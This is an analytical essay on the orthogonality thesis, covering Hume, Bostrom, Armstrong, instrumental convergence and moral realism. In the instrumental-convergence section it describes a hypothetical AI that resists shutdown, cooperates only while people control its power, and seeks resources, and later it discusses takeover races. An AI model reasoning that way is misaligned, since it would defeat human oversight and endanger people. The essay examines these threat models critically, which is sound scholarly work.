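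In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering (bringing about one outcome rather than another). They argue that minds tend to agree as they get better at prediction, but can get better at steering while still aiming for different outcomes.

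Their case for agreement in prediction starts with how to score a forecaster. Suppose the true probability of a blue sky is 0.8, and a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. An honest forecaster who says 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while one who claims to be certain of blue averages 0.8, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

A logarithmic rule instead awards the logarithm of that probability. A forecaster who reports *q* then expects 0.8 × ln *q* + 0.2 × ln(1 − *q*):

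| Reported probability of blue | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.59 |
| **0.8** | **−0.50** |
| 0.9 | −0.54 |
| 1 | minus infinity |

Reporting 0.8 gives the best expected score. The same holds for any other true probability, since the slope of the expected score is zero exactly where *q* equals that probability. Other rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares single out the logarithmic rule because it gives the same total whether we treat the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Developers use this rule to train today's AI models to predict.

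Forecasters with the same information who keep improving their scores will come to give similar answers, because they are predicting the same world. Systems that predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky may work in very different ways, but the good ones will predict similar images. Likewise, the loyal and corrupt keepers, reading the same river gauges, should arrive at the same probability of a flood.

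For steering, Yudkowsky and Soares turn to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between gambles, which offer various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem puts four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
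- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same in both, and likewise for any other percentage.

An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function U. Its preferences determine U except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that derives the agent's probabilities P from its preferences too, so one can infer both P and U from a consistent set of choices.

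All four conditions concern how preferences relate to one another. A keeper who prefers an unwarned flood to an alarm, and an alarm to a quiet night, can satisfy them all. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call the utility function a "completely free parameter".

The difference also affects how people discover mistakes. A keeper who expects a dry night and sees the river rise has evidence of a bad forecast, and more data may well correct it. But no measurement of the river could show the corrupt keeper that wanting a flood was a mistake. Still, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only that *their* conditions don't restrict which utility function U an agent has. A moral realist can accept the theorem and hold that some utility functions are unreasonable for other reasons.

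### Can an agent's predictions and preferences be separated?

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can build a superhuman predictor that does no steering, because good predictions take work. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves has to design an experiment, build the apparatus, and find stronger magnets when the first ones are too weak. Even deciding what to think about next requires a strategy. So they don't claim that a real mind has separate parts for prediction and steering.

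A pure predictor could be harmful, because a planner that pursues accurate predictions has a goal that can conflict with other people's welfare. For example, the quickest way to learn how fast a valley floods is to open the dam. In Good's theorem, information is "free" if the agent loses nothing by getting it, even if people in the valley are harmed. So the objection implies that a predictor has instrumental goals, such as obtaining better instruments, but not that it has a reason to be benevolent.

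Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, makes prediction and preference even harder to separate, because it represents preferences as expectations. In this theory, an animal in some sense expects its body to stay at a certain temperature, and when it gets too cold, it shivers or moves into the sun until the expectation comes true. The logarithm of an outcome's expected probability serves as its utility, and a further term favours actions likely to reduce uncertainty.

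We can rewrite the two keepers in this form. Dividing their gains and losses by 20 to set a scale, and converting the results into probabilities, gives:

| Outcome | Loyal keeper's preferred probability | Corrupt keeper's preferred probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, no alarm | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Alarm | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Flood without an alarm | 0.005 | 0.79 |

Both keepers also have an ordinary forecast, which puts the chance of a flood at 0.3, so the theory still has two sets of probabilities. After a run of dry nights, the keepers should lower the 0.3. The 0.79 is the corrupt keeper's preference for a flood, written as a probability. It represents what the keeper is trying to bring about, so dry nights are no reason to lower it.

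Prediction and preference would no longer be clearly separate if an agent also learned its preferred probabilities from experience. Better learning would then shift its goals towards whatever it observed most often, so an agent that learned in a valley with frequent floods would come to prefer floods.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, rejects the utility function, arguing in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, that no living thing maximises a single value. He pictures an ant's situation as a tent pegged to the ground along its edges, where touching the ground means death by starvation, cold, heat or some other cause. Evolution gives the ant signals such as hunger and fear to keep it away from the edges. Within the tent, the ant can take almost any path. A more intelligent creature can see the edges more clearly and wander closer to them,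 so it has more freedom.

His main evidence is that people's preferences can be circular. An agent that always moved to a higher value could never return to where it started, any more than a walker who only goes uphill can. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported circular preferences in 1969. He offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which each larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. People tended to choose the larger prize when the two gambles were next to each other in the series, but they chose the better chance when the gambles were at opposite ends.

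Tversky compared this to a car buyer who plans to buy the simplest model for $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference, and a good radio then adds only $47. The buyer keeps adding options until the car is fully equipped at $2,593, and then would rather have the simple one.

These choices violate transitivity, so no fixed utility function fits them, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply. Good's theorem doesn't apply either, because it defines the value of information in terms of U. Expected utility theory therefore describes people poorly in such cases. It can still serve as advice, and many people would want to correct circular preferences once someone pointed them out. But the buyer could make the preferences consistent by settling on either the simple car or the fully equipped one, so noticing the circle isn't enough to decide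 between them. Likewise, an agent with mixed motives could become consistent by dropping either the cruel ones or the kind ones.

Agüera y Arcas's second argument is that food, rest and sex can't substitute for one another, so an animal needs several signals, not just one number. This is less convincing, because a utility function can take many inputs and can rank food above rest for a hungry animal and below it for a tired one. He has a fair reply, that a function flexible enough to fit any behaviour explains nothing.

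If he is right about living things, U is at best a rough summary of what an agent wants, and "better by its own standard" may have no exact meaning. This doesn't support the third premise, which requires agents to reliably favour the best outcome for everyone. If evolution leaves a creature free to do anything that doesn't kill it, and intelligence widens that freedom, we have less reason to expect intelligent creatures to end up wanting the same thing. His criticism also threatens the first premise, since "the best outcome for everyone affected" seems to require a single scale too.

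### When other people know too

Good's theorem assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on whether the agent looks. That assumption can fail when other people know the agent can look. Suppose two skippers, Maria and Jon, supply a market where the price of a crate of fish is 12 minus the total number of crates. If each decides how much to bring without seeing the other's catch, each brings 4 crates and earns 16. Now suppose Maria can see how much Jon is bringing before she decides, and Jon knows this. He brings 6 crates, expecting her to cut back. Her best reply is to bring 3, which earns her 9. Being able to look lowers her earnings by 7 because it changes what Jon does. If she could look without his knowing, it wouldn't lower her earnings.

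Economists call Jon's position a first-mover advantage. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) showed that such cases are far from rare by proving that almost every game allows some small change that gives a player more information but leaves that player worse off, unless one restricts which changes to consider.

Shared knowledge can even leave everyone worse off. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer considered people who can trade before they know how an uncertain event will turn out. Suppose Ana's fields do well in wet years and Ben's in dry years, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Each year one of them harvests 49 sacks of corn and the other harvests 1. Their utility is the square root of the corn they end up with, so they dislike risk. If they agree beforehand to share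 the harvest equally, each gets 25 sacks every year and a utility of 5.

Now suppose someone announces next year's weather, perfectly accurately, before they can make the agreement. Whoever is going to harvest 49 sacks no longer has any reason to share. Before hearing it, each faces an equal chance of a utility of √49 = 7 or √1 = 1, an average of 4. Both expect to be worse off, and each would give up as many as 9 sacks a year to prevent the announcement, since 16 sacks for certain also have a utility of 4. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that such a community would pay someone who knew the future *not* to reveal it.

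The announcement would do no harm if Ana and Ben had already made a binding agreement. Hirshleifer also noted that foreknowledge can improve production, and that this gain may outweigh the loss. If knowing the weather let them plant better crops and raised the two harvests to 81 and 9 sacks, their expected utility would be (9 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6, and both would want the announcement even without sharing.

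A private forecast can enrich one person at other people's expense. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone owns claims to 200 units of corn in a good year and 80 in a bad one. A trader who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell the claims for a bad year, which are about to become worthless, and use the money to buy more claims for a good one. The trader ends up with 333 units instead of 200. The forecast produces no extra corn, so the gain comes entirely from other people. If everyone learns the news at once, prices adjust and nobody gains. People may therefore spend a great deal on private forecasts that do nothing for the community as a whole.

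The announcement hurts Ana and Ben only because neither cares about the other's harvest. If each gave the other's utility the same weight as their own, an accurate forecast would not hurt them, because whoever had the 49 sacks would still hand over 24 of them to raise their combined utility from 8 (7 + 1) to 10 (5 + 5).

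## Can a highly intelligent agent have any goal?

Even with a perfect flood forecast, the corrupt dam keeper still wants the floods to happen. Anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees ethical conduct has to deny that such a keeper could exist above some level of intelligence. David Hume gave the best-known reason for thinking such a keeper could.

### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He rejects the common view that people are virtuous only as far as reason governs their passions, his word for desires and emotions of every kind.

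In Hume's account, reason has two uses: working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and learning from experience what causes what. Neither can motivate us without a desire, which reasoning only directs. A merchant adds up his account with a customer because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. If he didn't care about the debt, the total wouldn't move him to act. Likewise, learning that one thing leads to another can't affect what we do if we are indifferent to both.

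Hume also argues that reason can't hold back a passion. Only an opposing impulse can do that, and if reason can't start an action, it can't produce such an impulse, so the restraint must come from another passion. This is why he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that a passion can't be true or false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but anger doesn't represent anything, any more than being over five feet tall does. At most, a passion can rest on a false belief. Someone who wants a piece of fruit because they think it's delicious will stop wanting it when they learn it isn't. Without such a mistake, there is nothing for reason to correct, even in a person who prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Hume adds that accepting one's own total ruin to spare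 a stranger the slightest unease isn't contrary to reason either. On his theory, then, intelligence is neutral between cruelty and saintliness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes Hume's argument from the two kinds of reasoning as largely empirical. Hume surveys the kinds of reasoning he knows and finds a desire behind every action they lead to. That doesn't rule out another kind of reasoning that moves people by itself, and some moral realists think moral reasoning does this. The entry also reports that interpreters disagree about whether Hume's argument from truth and falsity is sound.

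Hume also explains why reason might seem to make people good. Some desires, including benevolence and kindness to children, can be so calm that people barely feel them and mistake them for reason. For example, a woman might spend an evening comparing charities and then give to famine relief. If Hume is right, she was kind before she started and used reasoning only to choose the charity, even if she seems to have reasoned her way to kindness.

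### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom extends this separation to every possible agent. He pictures a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us, are close together in that space. A mind far from the cluster might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi.

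Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, so an agent's position on one doesn't fix its position on the other. He hedges the thesis with "more or less" and "in principle" because a very simple mind, such as that of a roundworm with 302 neurons, can't hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy.

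If Hume is right, no belief about what is good can motivate an agent unless the agent also has a suitable desire. That would support the thesis, but Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. Suppose that believing cruelty to be wrong always gives some motivation to avoid it. An intelligent torturer might feel that motivation but have a stronger desire to carry on. Or the torturer might never form the belief, if forming it takes more than skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom adds that someone might be able to build a system in which nothing corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and make it pursue any goal.

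Bostrom makes a similar reply to people who believe in objective moral facts that would move any fully rational agent. An agent could plan flawlessly and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp those facts. This reply makes the thesis hard to refute, but only because he defines intelligence so narrowly. Philosophers who want a broader definition could say that an agent with absurd goals isn't intelligent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* answers that the choice of word makes no practical difference. An agent that can build structures to capture a star's whole energy output is just as capable whether or not we call it intelligent.

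### From ideal agents to real ones

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. His colleague Stuart Armstrong defended it at much greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), where he starts by conceding that the thesis "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient, for example, would be unlikely ever to become intelligent. Other goals are too complicated to use. An agent couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years to check what the goal was.

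Armstrong excludes both kinds of goal and argues that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any of the remaining goals. These include goals that nobody could achieve. A mathematician can try to prove that classical logic is inconsistent, even if no such proof exists.

**Ideal agents.** Armstrong begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. At each turn AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It achieves the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The procedure is the same whatever the reward is for, so AIXI would plan equally well whether it was rewarded for feeding children or for starving them.

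No computer could run AIXI, because the calculation is infinite. Arbital also points out that a computable version of AIXI can pursue only goals that concern its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to redesign it so that its goal is for diamonds to exist. If a camera rewarded it for the sight of diamonds, a photograph of diamonds held up to the lens would produce the same reward. So AIXI shows that an ideal planner can pursue any reward signal, which is a slightly weaker claim than that it can pursue any goal.

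**Physically possible agents.** Armstrong next imagines giving an AIXI-like agent a goal and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue that goal as effectively as possible. If it succeeds, such a machine is possible, even though the agent that designed it is not physically possible. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goal, the designer would fail despite its unlimited intelligence, a human society would fail after trying for a million years with every incentive to succeed, and no course of training or evolution could produce the machine.

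This thought experiment doesn't prove that the designer would succeed, since it could find the machine only if such a machine were possible. Armstrong's next argument is more convincing. His opponent must also hold that the people of a rich and highly motivated society couldn't pursue G effectively themselves, which contradicts what we know about people. Arbital gives a similar example, in which aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and we wouldn't forget to eat or do useful research along the way. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem.

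A false belief about arithmetic interferes with planning whatever the agent's goal. A builder who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong number of beams for a hospital or a prison, while preferring to build prisons causes no such errors. So arguments like these don't imply, as a sceptic might object, that the large space of possible minds should also contain brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5.

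**Agents that people could build.** A human-level mind can have any goal that a person has ever had, and Armstrong notes that people have included saints, serial killers and "self-cannibals". He expects that anyone able to build a human-level AI could give it similar goals. He widens the range further by turning instrumental goals into final ones. Most people will do almost anything at gunpoint, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Similarly, a program could contain one part that measures progress towards a goal G and another that plans how to avoid punishment for failing at G. The program as a whole would then pursue G.

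The thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligent systems, because creating one might change its goals. Armstrong considers the claim that all such systems would converge on a few goals, and repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Convergence would also have to happen even if designers foresaw it and tried to prevent it. For example, a dictator who learned that superintelligent systems tend to become kind would do everything possible to stop that from happening.

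His best argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a decision. Suppose a human-level agent with goal G is connected to an oracle. The agent asks where each available action would lead and picks the one that best serves G. The combined system has superhuman foresight and still pursues G. The corrupt keeper with a perfect flood forecast is a small-scale example. A critic could object that the agent wouldn't know which actions to ask about, or that any real oracle would have aims of its own and might mislead the agent. But ordinary foresight often serves bad goals, and the critic would still need to explain why superhuman foresight never could.

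Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it. But intelligence guarantees ethics only if every sufficiently intelligent agent is ethical, so defenders of that guarantee have to rule out all of his examples.

### Why an indifferent agent can be dangerous

Bostrom thinks an agent that cares only about the digits of pi could be very dangerous, even though it has no wish to hurt anyone, because of what he calls instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. An agent will usually achieve more of what it wants if it continues to exist, keeps the same final goals, and has better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoids calling these goals "drives" because an agent can pursue them without having a drive to do so, just as few people have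 a drive to fill in tax returns but do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Suppose the town replaces its corrupt keeper with a machine whose only final goal is to calculate pi. Unlike the keeper, the machine gains nothing from a flood, but a fuller reservoir generates more electricity for its computers, so the machine keeps the water dangerously high. Its utility function gives no weight to the townspeople's losses. If they decide to switch it off, it has a reason to stop them, because it can't calculate more digits while it is off.

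Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to seek a lot of resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them in an afternoon. It might then keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each recount makes it slightly more certain that there are 32 and it has no other goal to pursue.

An agent can also behave well for instrumental reasons. While the townspeople control the machine's power supply, its best strategy may be to protect them and be pleasant to them. Bostrom warns against relying on this. If the machine came to expect that harming people would produce more digits than cooperating with them, it would start harming them at once, with no change in its goals.

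Researchers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Bostrom himself says that an agent with primitive technology or strong rivals may gain too little from extra resources to justify acquiring them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that agents with most possible goals would seek power, but that it may not predict very much, except about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. One difficulty is that we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a fortune is more useful than a seat in parliament for building a hospital, but less useful for changing the divorce laws. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a version strong enough to show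 that AI systems would disempower humanity.

These criticisms concern how much damage an indifferent agent would do, not whether it would be ethical. A machine that calculated pi in a locked room would harm nobody. But if it ignored a child drowning outside when it could easily have called for help, it wouldn't be choosing the best outcome for everyone affected.

### Possible, easy or common

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims, which need different evidence and threaten different parts of the argument.

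| Claim about highly intelligent agents with bad goals | What would support it | What it would defeat |
|---|---|---|
| They are possible | One coherent example | The claim that intelligence guarantees ethical conduct |
| They are no harder to build than those with good goals | A comparison of designs with equal abilities | The claim that intelligence itself screens out bad goals |
| They are as common, among agents that will exist, as intelligence and goals being unrelated would imply | Evidence about actual agents | The claim that intelligence makes ethical conduct likely |

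Arbital calls the claim about possibility the weak form of the thesis and the claim about difficulty the strong form. If a brilliant paperclip maker could exist only with a mental block that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that block also made it worse at science, the weak form would be true and the strong form false. Arbital defends the strong form, on which the agent needs no such block and the only difficulty is working out how to make paperclips.

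Neither form implies that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Suppose 50 of 100 modestly intelligent agents are benevolent, and 90 of 100 highly intelligent agents are. The other ten highly intelligent agents show that an agent can be highly intelligent without being benevolent. But an agent picked at random from all 200 has a 70% chance of being benevolent, and learning that it is highly intelligent should raise that estimate to 90%.

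The word "orthogonal" contributes to the confusion because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". Some of the original wording does too. Armstrong writes that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, which his arguments support. It could also mean that knowing how intelligent an agent is barely helps us predict what it wants, which his arguments don't support.

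Developers choose what to build and how to train it, and most of them don't want to build something that kills people. So even if most possible goals would be terrible for people, a highly intelligent agent would be almost certain to have a terrible one only if its goal were picked at random. Bostrom says we might predict a system's goals from its designers' intentions or, if it was copied from a human brain, from that brain. He also thinks a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. If so, the goals of actual agents might be predictable without being any more likely to be ethical.

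None of the three claims undermines the view that intelligence improves the conduct of agents that already care about others. The orthogonality thesis allows an agent to be both highly intelligent and benevolent.

### Does education improve what people want?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, just as some extraordinarily intelligent people care mostly about heroin. But he rejects the "practical version" of the orthogonality thesis. He believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", because it usually takes some effort to make an agent's goals so unrelated to its intelligence.

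Aaronson argues that if the practical version were true, education would help people get what they want without improving what they want. We should then hope that people who share our values are well educated and that everyone else stays ignorant. He thinks education has in fact improved people's goals by widening their sympathies, and he credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women.

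Sometimes we *should* hope that people stay ignorant. The corrupt keeper did the town more harm with a good forecast than without one. Aaronson agrees that the world would be better off if A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's nuclear programme, had never learned how to build the bomb, but his claim is about the overall effect of education.

Even if he is right about that, education involves much more than learning to predict. Teachers praise kindness and punish bullying, and pupils spend years among people unlike themselves. These influences might improve pupils' goals even if better forecasting contributed nothing. New information can also appeal to sympathies that a person already has. Someone who reads a former slave's memoir may turn against slavery because she already hates suffering and hadn't known how much slavery caused. A slave owner could read the same book to learn how people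 escape. If this is how education helped to end slavery, it is evidence that knowledge improves the conduct of people who already care.

JimV, a reader of Aaronson's, replied that evolution gave people both empathic and competitive drives, whereas engineers will choose the basic drives of AI systems. Aaronson called this "very well-said". This difference limits what we can learn about other agents from human history, because we have only ever educated minds that evolved to live with one another.

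Aaronson also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the more intelligent people, and that the professors who supported Hitler were mostly second-rate. But the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, and the Nazis also had the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Philipp Lenard and the gifted mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both of whom Armstrong lists among scientists who proved capable of evil. Many of the scientists who helped the Allies were Jewish refugees, and their flight from a government that wanted to kill them is not evidence that intelligence had made them moral.

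### Intelligence that evolved with values

Aaronson thinks intelligence and good goals tend to go together. Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* and argues that real intelligence can't work without values. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Evolution built value judgements like this into perception, so animals notice food and danger and ignore most of what is around them.

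According to Heylighen, thinking needs such a filter too. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent that tried to compare all its possible plans to find the one that would produce the most paperclips would never finish. Heylighen calls this the frame problem.

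He believes large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, avoid the problem because they learn from human writing how a text might plausibly continue. Because people's values shape what they write, the models learn those values along with the facts. He says that if someone asked such a model to design a system that maximised paperclip production, it would never suggest using human bodies as raw material.

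Chess is a poor example for his purposes. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence, by estimating how promising each position is and spending little time on the bad ones. These estimates measure only what matters for winning at chess. A paperclip maker could likewise learn which kinds of plan tend to produce paperclips. A fox's perception is also full of values, but those values don't benefit rabbits. So the frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs ways of telling what is relevant to its goals, but not that any of them involve concern for others.

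Heylighen also uses the frame problem to argue against instrumental convergence. An agent determined to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of them, including termites, rust and sunspots. This is a good argument against perfect planning, but people lock their doors without first listing every possible burglar, and a capable agent could likewise deal with the most likely obstacles.

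Heylighen's account of how language models learn is more persuasive, and it bears on whether intelligence and goals will be correlated in the agents people actually build. If a model learns its facts and its habits of judgement from human writing, greater ability might well come with greater decency. However, human writing also includes propaganda, fraud and the speeches of fictional murderers, and a system that predicts human writing well must be able to continue those too. Heylighen accepts that models need further training to refuse harmful requests.

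He also makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. Selection would favour those that did so most successfully, whether or not they were useful to people, and they might compete with us for electricity. Their intelligence would be as value-laden as an animal's, but their values could conflict with ours.

### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published in April 2026, also argues from competition between agents. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that competing agents come to pursue intelligence and resources as ends in themselves, not just as means. The essay grants that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that very strange minds are possible. It denies only that an agent that kept improving itself would remain devoted to something as simple as paperclips.

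As an agent devoted to making paperclips learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what "paperclip" meant in its new terms. It would also have to resist any change to itself that made it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to do neither, so it would tend to win. The essay finds a similar process in human history, where an urge to explore the next valley has grown into a desire to map radiation left over from the early universe.

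The handicap may be small, however. A paperclip maker can do science without loving it. As Arbital notes, it only has to see that research now will mean more paperclips later. In a discussion on Arbital's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano worked out how much a small handicap would matter in a race between two projects to take over the world. He assumed that the more productive project wins and that luck typically changes each project's productivity by a factor of two. A project that would otherwise be 5% less productive than its rival then wins about 48% of the time. The handicap matters more in a longer contest, where luck evens out. If each project's luck averaged out over 100 independent periods, the weaker one would win only about 30% of the time.

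A single quick race is the hardest case for the selection argument. An agent with a foolish goal could win once, disable all its rivals and face no further competition. The essay considers this the strongest objection, and replies that staying in control would still require great intelligence. That is probably true, but an agent with no rivals could use its intelligence to protect its paperclips without losing to an agent that valued intelligence more.

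Selection doesn't always favour intelligence either. One commenter pointed out that ants are very successful, and many simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete a few very clever ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

The author would change position if self-modifying systems protected whatever goals they inherited, or if agents that pursued intelligence regularly lost to agents with narrow aims. Whether an agent would have reason to keep its original goals is a separate question from whether competition would let it. Even if the selection argument is correct, it gives us no more reason to expect ethical conduct. The argument implies that intelligent agents will tend to want more intelligence, and its author expressly offers no assurance that they will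 be friendly.

Christiano was also unsure that every goal is equally compatible with great intelligence, and he thought most of the plausible exceptions would be bad news. An agent that wanted only to expand its own influence might not need to spend effort keeping its internal processes directed at anything else. A complicated goal would need more of that effort than a simple one. If some goals are a handicap, he thought human values were more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips.

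## Would an intelligent agent discover moral truths and act on them?

Moral realists have their own reason to doubt that a brilliant agent would devote itself to paperclips. If it is simply true that causing needless suffering is wrong, an agent clever enough to work out everything else should work that out too, and might then stop causing it. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a forum post, sets out the reasoning in six steps:

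1. There are true facts about morality.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
3. So they tend to have more true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that an act is wrong gives an agent a good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
5. So the final goals of superintelligent agents will probably fit their moral beliefs, which will probably be true.
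6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

The post concedes that this doesn't rule out a brilliant mind devoted to making paperclips. It argues against the stronger claim that intelligence barely constrains goals. It therefore supports the view that intelligence makes ethical conduct likely, but not that intelligence guarantees it.

One commenter replied that steps 2 to 4 describe tendencies of unknown strength, which aren't enough to justify the "probably" in step 6. Suppose moral truths exist, and a very intelligent agent has an 80% chance of finding them. If it finds them, it has an 80% chance of feeling some motive to act on them, and that motive has an 80% chance of prevailing over its other motives. The agent then has about a 51% chance of acting on moral truth (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a less intelligent agent has only a 50% chance of finding the truths and the other chances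 stay the same, the figure is 32%. Intelligence helps here, but even the more intelligent agent is only about as likely as not to act on moral truth.

### Can a good predictor find moral truths?

According to step 3, moral facts are one more part of the world to learn about. But much of the evidence that intelligent agents have truer beliefs comes from subjects in which mistakes become obvious, as when a predicted flood doesn't come. An agent with a wrong moral belief may never discover the mistake.

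Moral realists can answer that mathematics doesn't rely on experiments either. No experiment showed that there is no largest prime number, yet intelligent people are better at proving such things. An agent capable of taking over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics and logic, and it would be strange if its reasoning failed only in ethics.

Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a false theorem contradicts something they can prove, but a false moral view might not contradict anything. Suppose someone believes that pain matters whoever feels it, that pigs feel pain, and that the pain of pigs doesn't matter. These beliefs can't all be true. She could become consistent by starting to care about pigs, or by deciding that only human pain matters. She can't tell from logic alone which belief to give up.

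A moral realist would say that good reasoning can reveal moral truths as well as remove contradictions. An agent that thought hard about pain might come to see that it matters in a pig for the same reason that it matters in a person. This may be true, but the agent would need an ability to recognise what matters, and a system could predict and plan superbly without that ability. Highly intelligent philosophers who have studied ethics all their lives still disagree about what matters. They may not have thought for long enough, but their disagreement is a reason to doubt that intelligence is enough to discover moral truths.

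Some realists hold that we can discover moral facts by observation. If being right is the same as promoting welfare, an agent can find out which acts are right much as it finds out which drugs lower blood pressure. That makes step 3 easy to accept but step 4 harder, because an agent can know which drugs lower blood pressure without caring about anyone's blood pressure.

Another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Sharon Street in 2006, is that natural selection shaped people's basic moral attitudes according to what helped their ancestors reproduce. If moral truths don't depend on those attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two matched. Realists reply that evolution also gave people a general ability to reason, which they have used to criticise some of the attitudes they inherited. Even so, a realist who accepts that human moral beliefs may be badly wrong should also accept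 that moral truths might look bizarre to us.

### From moral judgement to action

Suppose an agent concludes that it would be wrong to let the town flood. Step 4 requires this conclusion to affect what the agent wants. Motivational internalists think it must have some effect, and externalists think it need not.

*Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* describes the usual debate between internalists and externalists. Internalists imagine someone who uses moral language but is never moved by it, and they expect us to hesitate to say that she is making moral judgements. Externalists reply that we can conceive of an amoralist, who makes sincere moral judgements but doesn't care about them. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists also point to everyday cases, including psychopaths and people with depression. For example, a severely depressed man might be certain that he ought to visit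 his sick mother but feel no inclination to get out of bed.

Some internalists, such as the philosopher Michael Smith, allow for the depressed man by weakening their claim. They say that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is practically rational, and that depression can interfere with practical rationality. But this version supports step 4 only if intelligent agents are practically rational in the required sense, which skill at prediction and planning doesn't ensure.

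The argument has a problem whether externalists or internalists are right. If externalists are right, a machine could correctly judge that flooding the town is wrong and have no motive to prevent it, so step 4 fails. If internalists are right, a machine without that motive hasn't made a real moral judgement, so step 3 fails instead. Such a machine might still know everything that people say about floods and wrongdoing, and predict exactly how a jury would vote, without being motivated to prevent the flood.

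A commenter on the forum post similarly distinguished between believing that a correct moral system exists and prohibits X, believing that X is wrong, and deciding not to do X. A historian can know when the code of honour required a gentleman to duel without believing that anyone ought to have done so.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a moral belief can motivate by itself. Hume thought it can't unless the agent also has a suitable desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), his view is probably still the dominant one, and some moral realists accept it, including Smith and Peter Railton. So someone can believe that moral truths exist without accepting step 4.

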